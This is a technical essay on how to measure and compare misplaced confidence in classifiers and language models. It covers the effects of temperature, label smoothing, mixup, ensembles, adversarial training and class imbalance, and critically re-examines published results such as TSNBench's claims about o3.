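The calibrated Model A satisfies this, since 0.675 / 0.075 and 0.90 / 0.10 are both 9. So does a classifier that is right 90% of the time and always reports 0.90, because 0.90 / 0.10 is 9. Perfect calibration fixes the ratio of misplaced confidence to doubt about right answers, but it does not fix their sizes, so a low ECE doesn't imply a low m0. Wenger and colleagues note that researchers on algorithmic fairness have found comparable relations between what they call generalised false positive and false negative rates.

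In the earlier example, one class has a true probability of 0.75 on every input, so the calibrated value of m0 is 0.75. Reporting 0.60 instead would lower m0 to 0.60, which looks better if m0 is the only measure, but it would also lower confidence on right answers to 0.60 and raise ECE from 0 to 0.15.

This happens because the measure compares confidence with the actual label, while the ideal forecaster can only know the label's probability. More generally, m0 and 1 − m1 always add up to 1 minus the confidence gap, so a change that doesn't change the gap can only move confidence error from one group of answers to the other. Lowering both figures requires a larger gap, and the inputs here contain no information that could widen it.

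### What lowers a network's confidence

Evaluators usually compare networks that different teams trained with different recipes, rather than one network at two temperatures. Several common ingredients of these recipes lower average confidence. Some work much like raising the temperature, while others also change how confidence differs between right and wrong answers.

**Early stopping.** The usual training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the true class. The penalty keeps falling as that probability approaches 1, so a network that already classifies every training example correctly can still reduce it by making its raw scores larger. Bai and colleagues describe the limiting case for logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier that adds up weighted inputs. If a flat boundary separates the training classes perfectly, continued training makes the weights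 grow without limit, and the outputs end up close to 0 or 1. Doubling all the weights doubles the raw scores, which has the same effect as setting T to 0.5.

Stopping training early leaves the weights smaller, which has an effect similar to raising the temperature. A penalty on large weights works similarly, and Bai and colleagues say that it generally reduces calibration error if it doesn't harm the direction of the weights too much. But stopping early also changes the classifier's answers. When Wenger and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, its ECE on the test set began to rise after 20 passes through the training data, while its error rate was still falling. A copy from the 20th pass would have had better calibration but made more mistakes than a later one. Comparing m0 between such copies therefore mixes the change in confidence with the change in answers.

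Average confidence also depends on the amount of training data. Bai and colleagues proved that logistic regression is overconfident even when examples far outnumber the weights and the data follow the model's formula. When examples are plentiful, the excess confidence is roughly proportional to the number of weights divided by the number of examples, so doubling the data roughly halves the excess. The proof assumes idealised, normally distributed inputs, but it suggests that two classifiers of the same design can differ in average confidence only because one was trained on more examples.

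Ordinary training sets the target to 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Label smoothing takes a small share α of that target and spreads it evenly over all K classes. With α = 0.1 and two classes, the targets become 0.95 and 0.05, so the loss now penalizes full confidence even in a right answer. A network that learned these targets perfectly would report (1 − α) × p + α/K for a class whose true probability is p. The calibrated Model A would report 0.928 and 0.59 instead of 0.975 and 0.60. Its average confidence would fall from 0.90 to 0.86 and its m0 from 0.675 to 0.658, again with the same answers in the same order of confidence.

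Real networks don't fit all their data equally well, and Xia and colleagues show that, among equally confident answers, label smoothing then lowers confidence more for those more likely to be right. Training adjusts the raw scores in small steps, and label smoothing adds a downward push on the largest score equal to α times the true probability that the answer is right. It also adds a constant term, which is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax. If two answers both have a confidence of 0.9, but one has a 95% chance of being right and the other a 50% chance, the pushes with α = 0.1 are 0.095 and 0.05.

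So label smoothing can lower m0 by lowering average confidence while making errors harder to pick out, which Xia and colleagues confirmed in experiments on photographs and street scenes. They add that the method is so common for ImageNet that many papers use it without mentioning it. An evaluator comparing published networks may therefore be unable to tell which ones were trained with it.

**Mixup** trains a network on blends of two examples and blends their labels in the same proportions. A picture made of 70% dog and 30% cat gets a target of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat", so the penalty is lowest when the network's confidence is 0.7. A network's outputs usually change gradually with its inputs, so training on blends is likely to lower its confidence somewhat on ordinary photographs too. Mixup and label smoothing are often used together, which makes it hard to attribute a low average confidence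 to either.

Some networks bound or normalise their outputs, so they can't produce large raw scores. For example, a network might score each class by the cosine of the angle between the image's features and a stored direction for that class. A cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so with ten classes, the most extreme case is a score of 1 for the chosen class and −1 for the other nine. The softmax then gives a confidence of e / (e + 9/e) = 0.45, where e ≈ 2.718. No answer's confidence can exceed 0.45, so m0 can't either, however poor the network is. With two classes the limit is 0.88. Engineers usually multiply the cosines by a fixed number to raise this limit, and that number acts as the inverse of a temperature.

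Normalising each input's scores separately can remove differences in confidence between inputs, which a single temperature for all inputs can't do. In the three-class car example, the scores 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.67, and the scores 4, 2 and 0 give 0.87. Dividing each set by its own length (the square root of the sum of its squares) turns both into 0.89, 0.45 and 0, so both inputs get the same confidence. Xia and colleagues use a version of this normalisation after training to undo the damage from label smoothing, and take the largest normalised score as the confidence. That score is no longer a probability, so its average over the errors isn't on the same scale as an ordinary m0.

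An ensemble averages the softmax probabilities of several separately trained networks and predicts the class with the highest average. Suppose two networks give "pedestrian" 0.9 and 0.8, while a third gives it 0.2 and gives "cyclist" 0.7. The networks' average confidence in their own predictions is 0.80. The ensemble predicts "pedestrian" with a confidence of only (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.63.

Wu and Gales (2021) explain in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that an ensemble's confidence can never be higher than its members' average. Each member gives the ensemble's chosen class at most as much probability as it gives its own top class, so the average can only stay the same or fall. They also conclude that an ensemble is underconfident if each member's average confidence equals its accuracy and the ensemble is more accurate than its members are on average, which is the usual reason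 for building one. The ensemble's average confidence is then at most the members' average accuracy, which is below the ensemble's own accuracy. Wu and Gales observed this underconfidence on small photographs in a hundred classes, and *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) reports a similar bias in ensembles that forecast El Niño, especially in short-range forecasts.

Unlike temperature scaling, ensembling lowers confidence only where members disagree. If they disagree mainly on inputs that the ensemble gets wrong, most of the reduction falls on errors, which is what an evaluator would want. Then m0 can fall a lot while average confidence, μ, hardly moves. With an error rate of 10%, lowering confidence by 0.10 on every error and leaving it unchanged on right answers lowers μ by only 0.01.

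## When the networks make different mistakes or choose among different numbers of classes

Ensembling and changes in training alter a network's answers as well as its confidence. So two networks with the same average confidence can still differ on m0, because each network's m0 is an average over its own errors.

### Fewer errors, higher m0

Suppose engineers correct 600 of Model A's 800 errors at 0.80 and leave every confidence as it was. The result is Model A2:

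| | Model A | Model A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors at 0.99 | 200 | 200 |
| Errors at 0.80 | 800 | 200 |
| Accuracy a | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Average confidence μ | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| Misplaced confidence m0 | 0.838 | 0.895 |
| Misplaced confidence per input e × m0 | 0.084 | 0.036 |

At no threshold does A2 make more errors than A, yet its m0 is worse. The 600 corrected errors had less confidence than the average error, so removing them raises the average of the rest. If engineers remove k of n errors, and the removed ones have a mean confidence of r, m0 changes by

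k × (m0 − r) / (n − k).

For A2 this is 600 × 0.038 / 400 = 0.057. Correcting the 200 errors at 0.99 instead would have lowered m0 to 0.80.

Real improvements may often resemble A2, since a small change in the raw scores is enough to correct a borderline answer. Better training also can't remove a confident "error" that is really a labelling mistake. *Bayes-TrEx* (2020) examined 84 handwritten digits that a classifier apparently got wrong with a confidence of at least 0.85, and found that 60 were mislabelled.

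In the last two rows of the table, m0 is the network's average confidence when it is wrong, and e × m0 is the confidence it places in wrong answers, averaged over all its answers. The first matters to a doctor who hopes a low number will warn her of a mistake. Neither figure shows that A2 still makes the 200 errors at 0.99. With a threshold of 0.90, the system acts on those 200 errors whether it uses A or A2. If reviewers catch every error below the threshold, A2 is no safer than A and only saves them some corrections.

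Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, give an example in which the two figures conflict more sharply. Two classifiers predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay put. The first is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. The second is right only 40% of the time, but it reports 0.6 when right and 0.4 when wrong. The first has an m0 of 0.95 and an e × m0 of 0.048, while the second has 0.40 and 0.24. An investor who can skip trades might still prefer the second, because ignoring every prediction at 0.4 leaves no losing trades, but an investor who has to trade every day would not.

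### Reporting accuracy beside m0

The easiest remedy is to print accuracy next to m0, so that readers can see when the error sets differ in size. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, discuss the same remedy for measures of error detection, but point out that anyone who wants a single ranking must then decide how much weight to give each number.

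Multiplying m0 by the error rate fixes how much the number of errors counts relative to their confidence, but this weighting is not always sensible. A network that made 500 errors on Model A's test, all at 0.99 confidence, would have an e × m0 of 0.050, better than Model A's 0.084. That ranking is right if the system acts on every answer, since Model A makes 1,000 errors. But with a confidence threshold of 0.90, the system would act on all 500 of the network's errors and only 200 of Model A's.

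### Comparing error detection at unequal accuracy

Unequal accuracy also distorts measures of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue that evaluators can't directly compare these scores between networks. Each network makes different mistakes, so detecting them is a different problem for each network, and some of these problems are easier than others.

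Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed the effect in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, using a network trained on small photographs in ten classes. They turned its least confident right answers into errors without changing any confidence values, which is roughly the reverse of the step from A to A2.

| Errors added (of 10,000 images) | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 0.937 |
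| 20 | 95.1% | 0.942 |
| 100 | 94.3% | 0.958 |
| 300 | 92.3% | 0.981 |

The altered network is never more accurate than the original at any threshold, yet its AUROC keeps rising. Its m0 would also fall if the added errors have lower confidence than the existing ones. From Model A to A2, AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.66. A related score, the area under the precision-recall curve, more than doubled in the same experiment as the altered network. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) describes the same difficulty with that score, which can rise because error detection improves or because the network makes more errors.

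Galil and colleagues reply that the effect is likely only in contrived networks, since a real network that changed its answer would probably change its confidence too. Across 523 ImageNet networks, they found a rank correlation of only 0.03 between AUROC and accuracy, which is good evidence against the claim that AUROC generally favours inaccurate networks. But this figure combines families with strong correlations in opposite directions, such as −0.70 among 15 EfficientNetV2 networks and 0.84 among 31 vision transformers. For two networks from one family, a difference in accuracy could still explain much of the difference in AUROC.

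Their other reply is less convincing. They note that adding enough errors would produce a network with perfect separation, whose answers users could trust without risk above some confidence threshold. But the original network makes no errors above that threshold either, so its users already have the same benefit.

E-AURC is one attempt to remove the effect of accuracy. It averages the error rate among accepted answers over every possible coverage (the share of inputs on which the system acts), then subtracts the lowest average possible with the same number of errors. Shin and Kim treat it as comparable between networks of different accuracy. Galil and colleagues disagree and give a strong counterexample. Two networks give every answer the same confidence, so their confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones, but one network is right 20% of the time and the other 80%. Their E-AURCs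 are 0.318 and 0.178, where lower is better. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) cautiously interprets E-AURC alongside a measure of classification performance.

The same question arises for language models. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) warn that models may differ in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones simply because they differ in skill at the task. For tasks with two possible answers, they borrow a remedy from psychology. It compares d′, which measures how well the model tells the two answers apart, with meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. If the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1, the ratings use all the available information.

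In one task, models had to detect whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp or Mistral-Medium-2508, but the differences in the ratio were too small or uncertain to matter in practice. The method relies on assumptions about how confidence arises, and recent work disputes that the ratio is fully independent of task skill.

All these comparisons are less reliable when there are few errors. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), gpt-4.1-mini was more accurate than gpt-4.1-nano on 108 questions (96.3% against 94.4%) but had a lower AUROC (0.786 against 0.873). The two models made only four and six errors, so one different answer could change the result considerably. A stronger model, gpt-5.5, made no errors, so its AUROC and m0 are undefined.

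### Comparing on shared errors

An evaluator can instead compare two networks only on the inputs that both get wrong, which *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) calls the joint error set. All of A2's errors are also errors of Model A, so their joint set has 400 inputs, and both networks have a mean confidence of 0.895 on it. The comparison correctly shows that A2 is no more confident in any mistake than A was. But it leaves out the 600 errors that A2 no longer makes, so it doesn't count that improvement.

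The dropped errors can be the dangerous ones. Suppose networks F and G make 400 errors each:

| Inputs | Number | Mean confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 300 | 0.60 for F and 0.60 for G |
| Only F wrong | 100 | 0.65 |
| Only G wrong | 100 | 0.99 |

On the shared errors, F and G tie at 0.60. Over all their errors, m0 is 0.61 for F and 0.70 for G. If the 100 errors that only G makes are pedestrians it classifies as empty road, comparing only the shared errors leaves out the most important difference. Publishing all three rows takes little effort and avoids this problem.

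The shared set can also represent one network much better than the other. In *EpiLens* (2026), two language models labelled 122 research papers by geography, five times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro mislabelled 12 papers at least once and Gemini 2.5 Flash mislabelled 23, with 11 in common. A comparison on those 11 would include 92% of the papers Pro mislabelled but only 48% of those Flash mislabelled. Error Jaccard, as *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) calls it, measures the overlap by dividing the number of shared errors by the number of inputs that either model gets wrong. Here it is 11/24, or 0.46.

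*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports confidence on questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude models both got wrong. It measures confidence by how often a model's repeated answers agree. Mean confidence was between 0.84 and 0.93 for GPT-4.1 and between 0.70 and 0.87 for the Claude models, but two of the sets of shared errors had only 15 and 12 questions. GPT-4.1 may also be more consistent on every question, right or wrong, and using the same questions doesn't correct for that difference in average confidence.

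The paper also mentions flawed questions as a possible reason for shared errors. When a label is wrong, every network that answers correctly is marked wrong, so labelling mistakes are concentrated among the shared errors. If 50 of Model A's errors at 0.99 are labelling mistakes that A2 shares, they make up 5% of Model A's errors but 12.5% of the shared errors.

Even so, using the same inputs can reveal a lot. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) compared the logit gap, a confidence score, for right and wrong answers from language models that had answered each question several times. When the two answers were to different questions, the right one scored higher about 80% of the time. When they were to the same question, this fell to 58%, not far above chance. About 99% of the pairs were from different questions, so the overall AUROC was also 0.80. Much of the models' apparent ability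 to detect errors therefore came from differences between questions.

### The floor under confidence

With K classes, the softmax shares add up to 1, so the largest is at least their average, 1/K. This minimum is 0.5 with two classes, 0.1 with ten and 0.001 with a thousand. A confidence of 0.55 is nearly a guess in a two-class task, where the other class has 0.45, but it usually shows a clear preference in a thousand-class task. If the other 999 classes split the remaining 0.45 evenly, the chosen class has about 1,200 times the share of each of them.

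To compare m0 between tasks, an evaluator can rescale it so that the floor becomes 0 and certainty stays at 1:

rescaled m0 = (m0 − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K).

Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier of film reviews had an m0 of 0.74 with two classes, and their classifier of newsgroup posts had 0.53 with fifteen. Rescaling gives 0.48 and 0.50, so most of the difference could come from their different floors. In the share-price example, the cautious classifier's 0.40 is barely above the three-class floor of 0.33 and rescales to 0.10.

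An operator should set the confidence threshold on the original scale rather than the rescaled one, because 45% of a calibrated classifier's answers at 0.55 are wrong however many classes there are. Rescaling can also mislead when a thousand-class classifier gives its answer 0.55 and another class 0.44, since the choice is then almost a coin toss between two classes.

Merging classes changes both the scale of the confidences and which answers are wrong. Suppose a network gives three dog breeds 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, and gives "cat" 0.25. Its answer is the first breed, at 0.30. If an evaluator adds the three breeds together, the answer becomes "dog", at 0.75. If the animal is a dog of the second breed, merging turns an error at 0.30 into a right answer. If it is a cat, the answer is still wrong, but its confidence rises from 0.30 to 0.75.

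Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) avoid part of this problem in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* by testing the same 6,466 network designs on each of three image collections, which have 10, 100 and 120 classes. Within each collection, every design has the same floor.

### When errors gather in rare classes

Even with the same classes, m0 depends on how common each class is in the test set. Take an invented network that screens scans for a disease:

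| True class | Scans | Errors | Error rate | m0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 9,500 | 95 | 1% | 0.60 |
| Diseased | 500 | 100 | 20% | 0.95 |
| All | 10,000 | 195 | 2% | 0.78 |

The network misses a fifth of the diseased patients and assigns very high confidence to those wrong answers, even though the overall figures look moderate. If the same network is used at a clinic where 20% of scans show the disease, with the same error rates and confidences in each class, it makes 80 errors on healthy scans and 400 on diseased ones. Its m0 rises from 0.78 to 0.89, although the network hasn't changed.

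Reporting the error rate and m0 for each class solves both problems. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach in a test of whether models remember if they saw an item or imagined it. Confidence was lower for imagined items, and the models classified all of those correctly. To keep these differences out of the result, the paper measured how well confidence detects errors on the seen items alone. Some models made no errors on the seen items either, so the measure was undefined for those models.

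Per-class figures also matter because some errors do more harm than others. *CheXbreak* (2021) studied programs that identify wrong diagnoses from chest X-rays. Even when a program found the errors with an AUROC above 0.9, reversing the diagnoses it flagged did not necessarily lead to better ones. One reason is that this AUROC ignores whether the patient has the disease, so a missed disease counts the same as a false alarm. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) warns against confusing how rare a class is with how harmful its errors are. Which classes to report separately should depend on the harm an error does.

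Evaluators can group errors by the true class or by the network's answer. Grouping by true class shows how confidently the network misses a disease. Grouping by answer suits the operator, who sees the answer but not the true class and needs to know how much to trust a confident "healthy". With two classes the groups are the same, because every missed disease is a wrong "healthy", but with more classes they differ. Jung and colleagues publish confusion matrices, which count the inputs for each pair of true class and answer. The matrices give the error counts for either grouping, but calculating m0 also requires the confidence of each error.

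Splitting the errors leaves few in each group. ImageNet's usual test set has 50 images per class, so a network with 86% accuracy makes about seven errors in a typical class, too few for a reliable average. An evaluator can instead combine classes whose errors have similar consequences, and should choose the groups before seeing the results.

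## Published comparisons and what they show

When a paper reports that one classifier is less overconfident than another, readers can often tell from the paper's other figures whether this is because the classifier's confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones, because it makes different mistakes, or simply because it is less confident in every answer.

### Networks trained to resist attacks

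An adversarial attack makes a network misclassify an image, often with high confidence, by adding noise that is usually too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial training counters this by including attacked images in the training set. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compares the confidence of 71 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with that of normally trained networks of the same designs. Most of these networks sort the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes.

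They tested the networks on clean images and on images altered by two attacks. PGD finds damaging noise using the network's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output. Many of the networks had been trained on PGD or a similar attack. Squares doesn't use gradients and instead makes random changes to an image until the network's answer changes.

The main plot has one point for each network, with confidence when right (m1) on the horizontal axis and misplaced confidence (m0) on the vertical axis. Lines connect points with the same ratio of m0 to m1. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary networks are highly confident whether they are right or wrong. The adversarially trained networks have lower m0, but also lower m1.

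The ratio lines don't separate a general drop in confidence from a real improvement, because a change of temperature moves a network from one line to another. Model A shows this:

| | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence when right m1 | 0.965 | 0.876 | 0.736 |
| Misplaced confidence m0 | 0.838 | 0.715 | 0.620 |
| m0 / m1 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 2 improves Model A's ratio, although the model gives the same answers in the same order of confidence. Both averages approach 1 at very low temperatures and the floor of 0.5 at very high temperatures, so the ratio approaches 1 at both extremes and is lower in between. A very confident network can therefore move to a better line just by becoming less confident.

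Grabinski and colleagues also compared ROC curves, which depend only on the order of the confidences. On clean images, the average curves of the two groups were very similar. They list the area under the curve (AUROC) for six CIFAR-10 networks of two designs:

| Design and training | Clean | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, ordinary | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
| PreActResNet-18, adversarial | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
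| PreActResNet-18, adversarial, new pooling | 0.890 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarial | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarial, new activation | 0.897 | 0.976 | 0.988 |

On clean images, all four adversarially trained networks separate right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than the ordinary network of the same design. Differences in accuracy may explain some of this gap, but there is no sign that the adversarially trained networks' lower confidence makes their errors easier to find.

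The result under PGD is different. An AUROC of 0.094 means wrong answers almost always have higher confidence than right ones, so a confidence threshold would do worse than chance. The adversarially trained networks score above 0.95. A general drop in confidence can't explain a reversal this large, so adversarial training makes confidence more useful against gradient-based attacks.

The evidence for Squares is less clear. The adversarially trained networks do better in the table, but Grabinski and colleagues conclude from the whole collection that both groups detect errors about equally well under this attack. They suspect that adversarial training overfits to the kind of attack it uses. They also tested blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images. The adversarially trained networks had much lower m0 on these, but their confidence separated right from wrong answers less well when the corruption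 changed the colours, as fog and contrast changes do, and m0 alone would not have shown this.

The claim in the paper's title is therefore partly right. Adversarially trained networks have less confidence in their wrong answers, and under gradient-based attacks their confidence is a much better guide to errors. But on clean images, an operator who adjusts the threshold to each network gains little or nothing. Grabinski and colleagues accept that these networks are not better calibrated in general, but still conclude that being less overconfident makes them better suited to safety-critical uses, which doesn't follow for clean images.

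Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy. One of the adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 networks misclassifies 10.3% of clean images, compared with 4.9% for its ordinary counterpart. Its misplaced confidence per input, e × m0, is therefore lower than the counterpart's only if its m0 is less than 48% of the counterpart's. For example, if the counterpart's m0 were 0.80, the adversarially trained network's m0 would have to be below 0.38.

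The two networks in a pair can also differ in their training data. Some of the adversarially trained networks learned from additional images, but Grabinski and colleagues trained the ordinary CIFAR networks without any. Average confidence can depend on the amount of training data, so this difference, rather than adversarial training, could account for some of the results.

### Four networks with unusually low confidence

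Four networks in the CIFAR-10 plot are much less confident than the rest, both when right and when wrong. They come from two designs, each trained both with and without adversarial training. One design normalises its features and the weights of its last layer, which limits the size of the raw scores. The other is an ensemble of three networks. Confidence is low with either kind of training, so the designs probably cause it.

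The low confidence doesn't make these networks' errors easier to detect. Grabinski and colleagues describe the networks as underconfident when right and comparatively confident when wrong. The ordinary network with normalised features classifies only 76.3% of clean images correctly, the lowest accuracy of any ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the paper, yet a ranking by m0 alone would place it among the best four.

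Low confidence and low accuracy also occur together in *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (Lu, Osband and colleagues, 2022). The paper tested image networks on ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because ResNet-50, a widely used network, gets them wrong. It compared single networks, ensembles of up to 30 ResNet-50s, and networks with an epinet, a small added network that estimates uncertainty.

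The networks' average confidence on these photographs was between 34% and 42%. Accuracy was below 10% even with an epinet, so almost every answer was wrong and m0 was close to average confidence. (In the identity m0 = μ − a × (m1 − m0), the last term almost disappears when a is small.)

Lu and colleagues also measured the share of all photographs that a model got wrong with more than 95% confidence. That share was below 5% for every model and lowest for the ensembles. But they point out that the ensembles were also much less accurate than the other models. The ensembles' members are all ResNet-50 networks, the kind the photographs were chosen to fool, so averaging their answers may not have corrected many mistakes.

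### Training methods that improve calibration

In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) tested whether training methods designed to reduce overconfidence make errors easier to find. They trained four network designs on CIFAR-10 and its hundred-class counterpart, CIFAR-100, using ordinary training and each of five such methods. They ran every experiment three times.

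Two of the methods were mixup and label smoothing, which lower confidence by softening the training labels. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well. CS-KD penalises differences between the network's outputs for images of the same class, and the L1 method penalises large raw scores.

The methods did improve calibration. For the ResNet110 design on CIFAR-10, mixup lowered the ECE from 4.1% to 3.0%, and focal loss lowered it to 1.6%. But AUROC did not improve:

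| Training on CIFAR-10 | ResNet110 | WideResNet | DenseNet | ConvMixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.920 |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 0.919 | 0.923 | 0.913 |
| L1 penalty | 0.872 | 0.911 | 0.914 | 0.884 |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.903 |
| CS-KD | 0.859 | 0.881 | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 0.853 | 0.845 | 0.860 |

Every method has a lower AUROC than ordinary training on every design, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for a total of 40 comparisons. Some differences are too small to matter. For example, the difference for focal loss on ResNet110 is well within the variation between runs. But label smoothing lowers AUROC by between 0.06 and 0.09 on CIFAR-10 with all four designs.

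The effects are smaller on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, label smoothing lowers AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02. On ImageNet, a single network design had an AUROC of 0.859 with ordinary training, 0.857 with mixup, 0.851 with label smoothing and 0.848 with focal loss.

Mixup's results are more mixed than its AUROC alone suggests. On CIFAR-100, it beat ordinary training in three of the four designs on AURC, the average error rate among accepted answers over all levels of coverage. AURC also rewards accuracy, so a network can improve on it by making fewer mistakes, even if its confidence is slightly worse at identifying those that remain. On E-AURC, which corrects for accuracy, mixup was ahead in only one of the four. An operator may still prefer the mixup network, because the number of wrong answers accepted is what matters in use.

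Zhu and colleagues explain that these methods often reduce overconfidence simply by bringing average confidence closer to accuracy. A table of m0 would probably also show improvement.

### Where label smoothing does its damage

Label smoothing lowers AUROC the most, but it does little damage at a lenient threshold. Zhu and colleagues set a threshold that accepts 95% of a network's right answers and measured the share of its errors that also passed. On CIFAR-10, this share was 45.0% for ResNet110 with ordinary training and 44.8% with label smoothing. In the other three designs, label smoothing changed the share by no more than two percentage points, raising it in some and lowering it in others.

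So at a lenient threshold, label smoothing does little harm. The loss in AUROC must come mostly from stricter thresholds, which means some errors are among the network's most confident answers. AURC, which also covers strict thresholds, rose from 1.0% to 2.5% for ResNet110 and from 0.5% to 1.7% for WideResNet.

Xia and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. To isolate the effect of label smoothing, they trained their networks from scratch, changed only the amount of smoothing, and left out mixup and similar methods. They used two network designs for ImageNet, evaluated on 40,000 photographs, and a third that labels every pixel in street scenes from the Cityscapes collection.

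Label smoothing slightly reduced the error rate when the networks answered almost everything. As the threshold rose, the networks with label smoothing soon did worse than those without it, and more smoothing widened the gap. When Xia and colleagues allowed an error rate of only 1% among accepted answers on ImageNet, every network with label smoothing had to reject almost all the photographs. These networks would be nearly useless to an operator with that limit, even if their average confidence on errors was low.

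In one street scene, a network trained with label smoothing and an ordinary network trained without it both mistook part of a pavement for road. The ordinary network's confidence was much lower in this area than in its other answers, while the label-smoothed network's confidence there was among its highest. A car that used confidence to decide where to slow down would get a warning only from the ordinary network.

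Xia and colleagues also found that label smoothing was used to train many accurate public ImageNet networks that rank their answers poorly by confidence, including some in Galil and colleagues' collection. This is consistent with the controlled experiments, but it doesn't prove that label smoothing caused the poor rankings, because those networks differ in other ways.

### Lowering confidence mainly on errors

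Training can also improve separation. Zhu and colleagues combined two techniques that look for flat minima, which are weight settings where small changes hardly affect a network's training penalty. They reasoned that such a network would have a wider margin between its right and wrong answers. They aimed to lower confidence on errors and keep it high on right answers, much like the targeted cut to Model A's confidence. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet110, the combination raised AUROC from 0.908 to 0.938, while the best earlier method they tested reached 0.929.

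In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to methods for recognising inputs from classes absent from the training data. Many of these methods also made ordinary errors harder to find, but for a different reason. They lowered confidence on some correctly classified inputs, which brought it closer to the confidence on misclassified ones. A system that has to reject both unfamiliar objects and misclassified familiar ones therefore needs to be tested on each task separately.

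### A language model that is rarely confident when wrong

The same problem arises when a language model states its confidence in words or numbers. *TSNBench* (Debnath, Bujosa and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 language models on Time-Sensitive Networking, a set of standards for guaranteeing that data arrives on time in cars, aircraft and factories. Five experts checked the 939 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question three times and gave a confidence score with each answer, so confidence here is the model's own statement rather than a softmax share.

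Debnath and colleagues call a wrong answer "confidently wrong" if its stated confidence is at least 0.8. Only 3.4% of the errors made by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, met this definition. They therefore call o3 the safest of the 16 "from a calibration perspective", although it has the highest ECE. Three other models had almost the same accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Errors with confidence ≥ 0.8 |
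|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94.7% | 0.752 | 0.195 | 3.4% |
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 0.877 | 0.072 | 51.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (Thinking) | 94.7% | 0.920 | 0.024 | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.3% | 0.937 | 0.018 | 86.6% |

The share of confident errors rises with average confidence. o3's accuracy exceeds its average confidence by 0.195, which is also its ECE. By the theorem that links this difference to ECE, they can be equal only if o3 is underconfident at practically every level of confidence.

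Even on its right answers, o3's average confidence (m1) is below 0.8. Its average confidence over all answers is 0.752, and 94.7% of its answers are right, so m1 would be 0.752 / 0.947 = 0.79 if its confidence in every wrong answer were zero, and lower otherwise. The 0.8 cutoff is therefore above o3's typical confidence, and we would expect few of its errors to reach it even if its confidence were unrelated to whether an answer was right.

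We can use the Brier scores in the paper to check whether o3's confidence is unusually informative. A Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Part of the score is the squared difference between average confidence and accuracy. Subtracting that part removes the effect of confidence being too low or too high overall. For comparison, a model that always gave its own accuracy as its confidence would score a × e.

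| Model | Brier score | After subtracting the overall difference | Constant confidence (a × e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.0852 | 0.0473 | 0.0502 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0475 | 0.0422 | 0.0475 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (Thinking) | 0.0487 | 0.0480 | 0.0502 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0429 | 0.0427 | 0.0448 |

After this correction, o3 improves on constant confidence by about 0.003, DeepSeek and Claude by about 0.002, and GPT-5 by about 0.005. So o3's confidence carries some information about its errors, but not noticeably more than the other models' does, and GPT-5's appears to carry more. The check is rough because it corrects each model's average confidence but not the spread, and because each model got only about 50 questions wrong per run.

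General underconfidence therefore explains most of o3's apparent advantage. If a system's threshold is fixed at 0.8, o3 would let fewer errors through, but it might also send a large share of right answers to a reviewer. If the threshold can be changed, an operator could get similar caution from GPT-5 by raising it. To choose between the models, the operator needs to know how many right answers each would send to a reviewer when their thresholds are set to stop the same number of errors.

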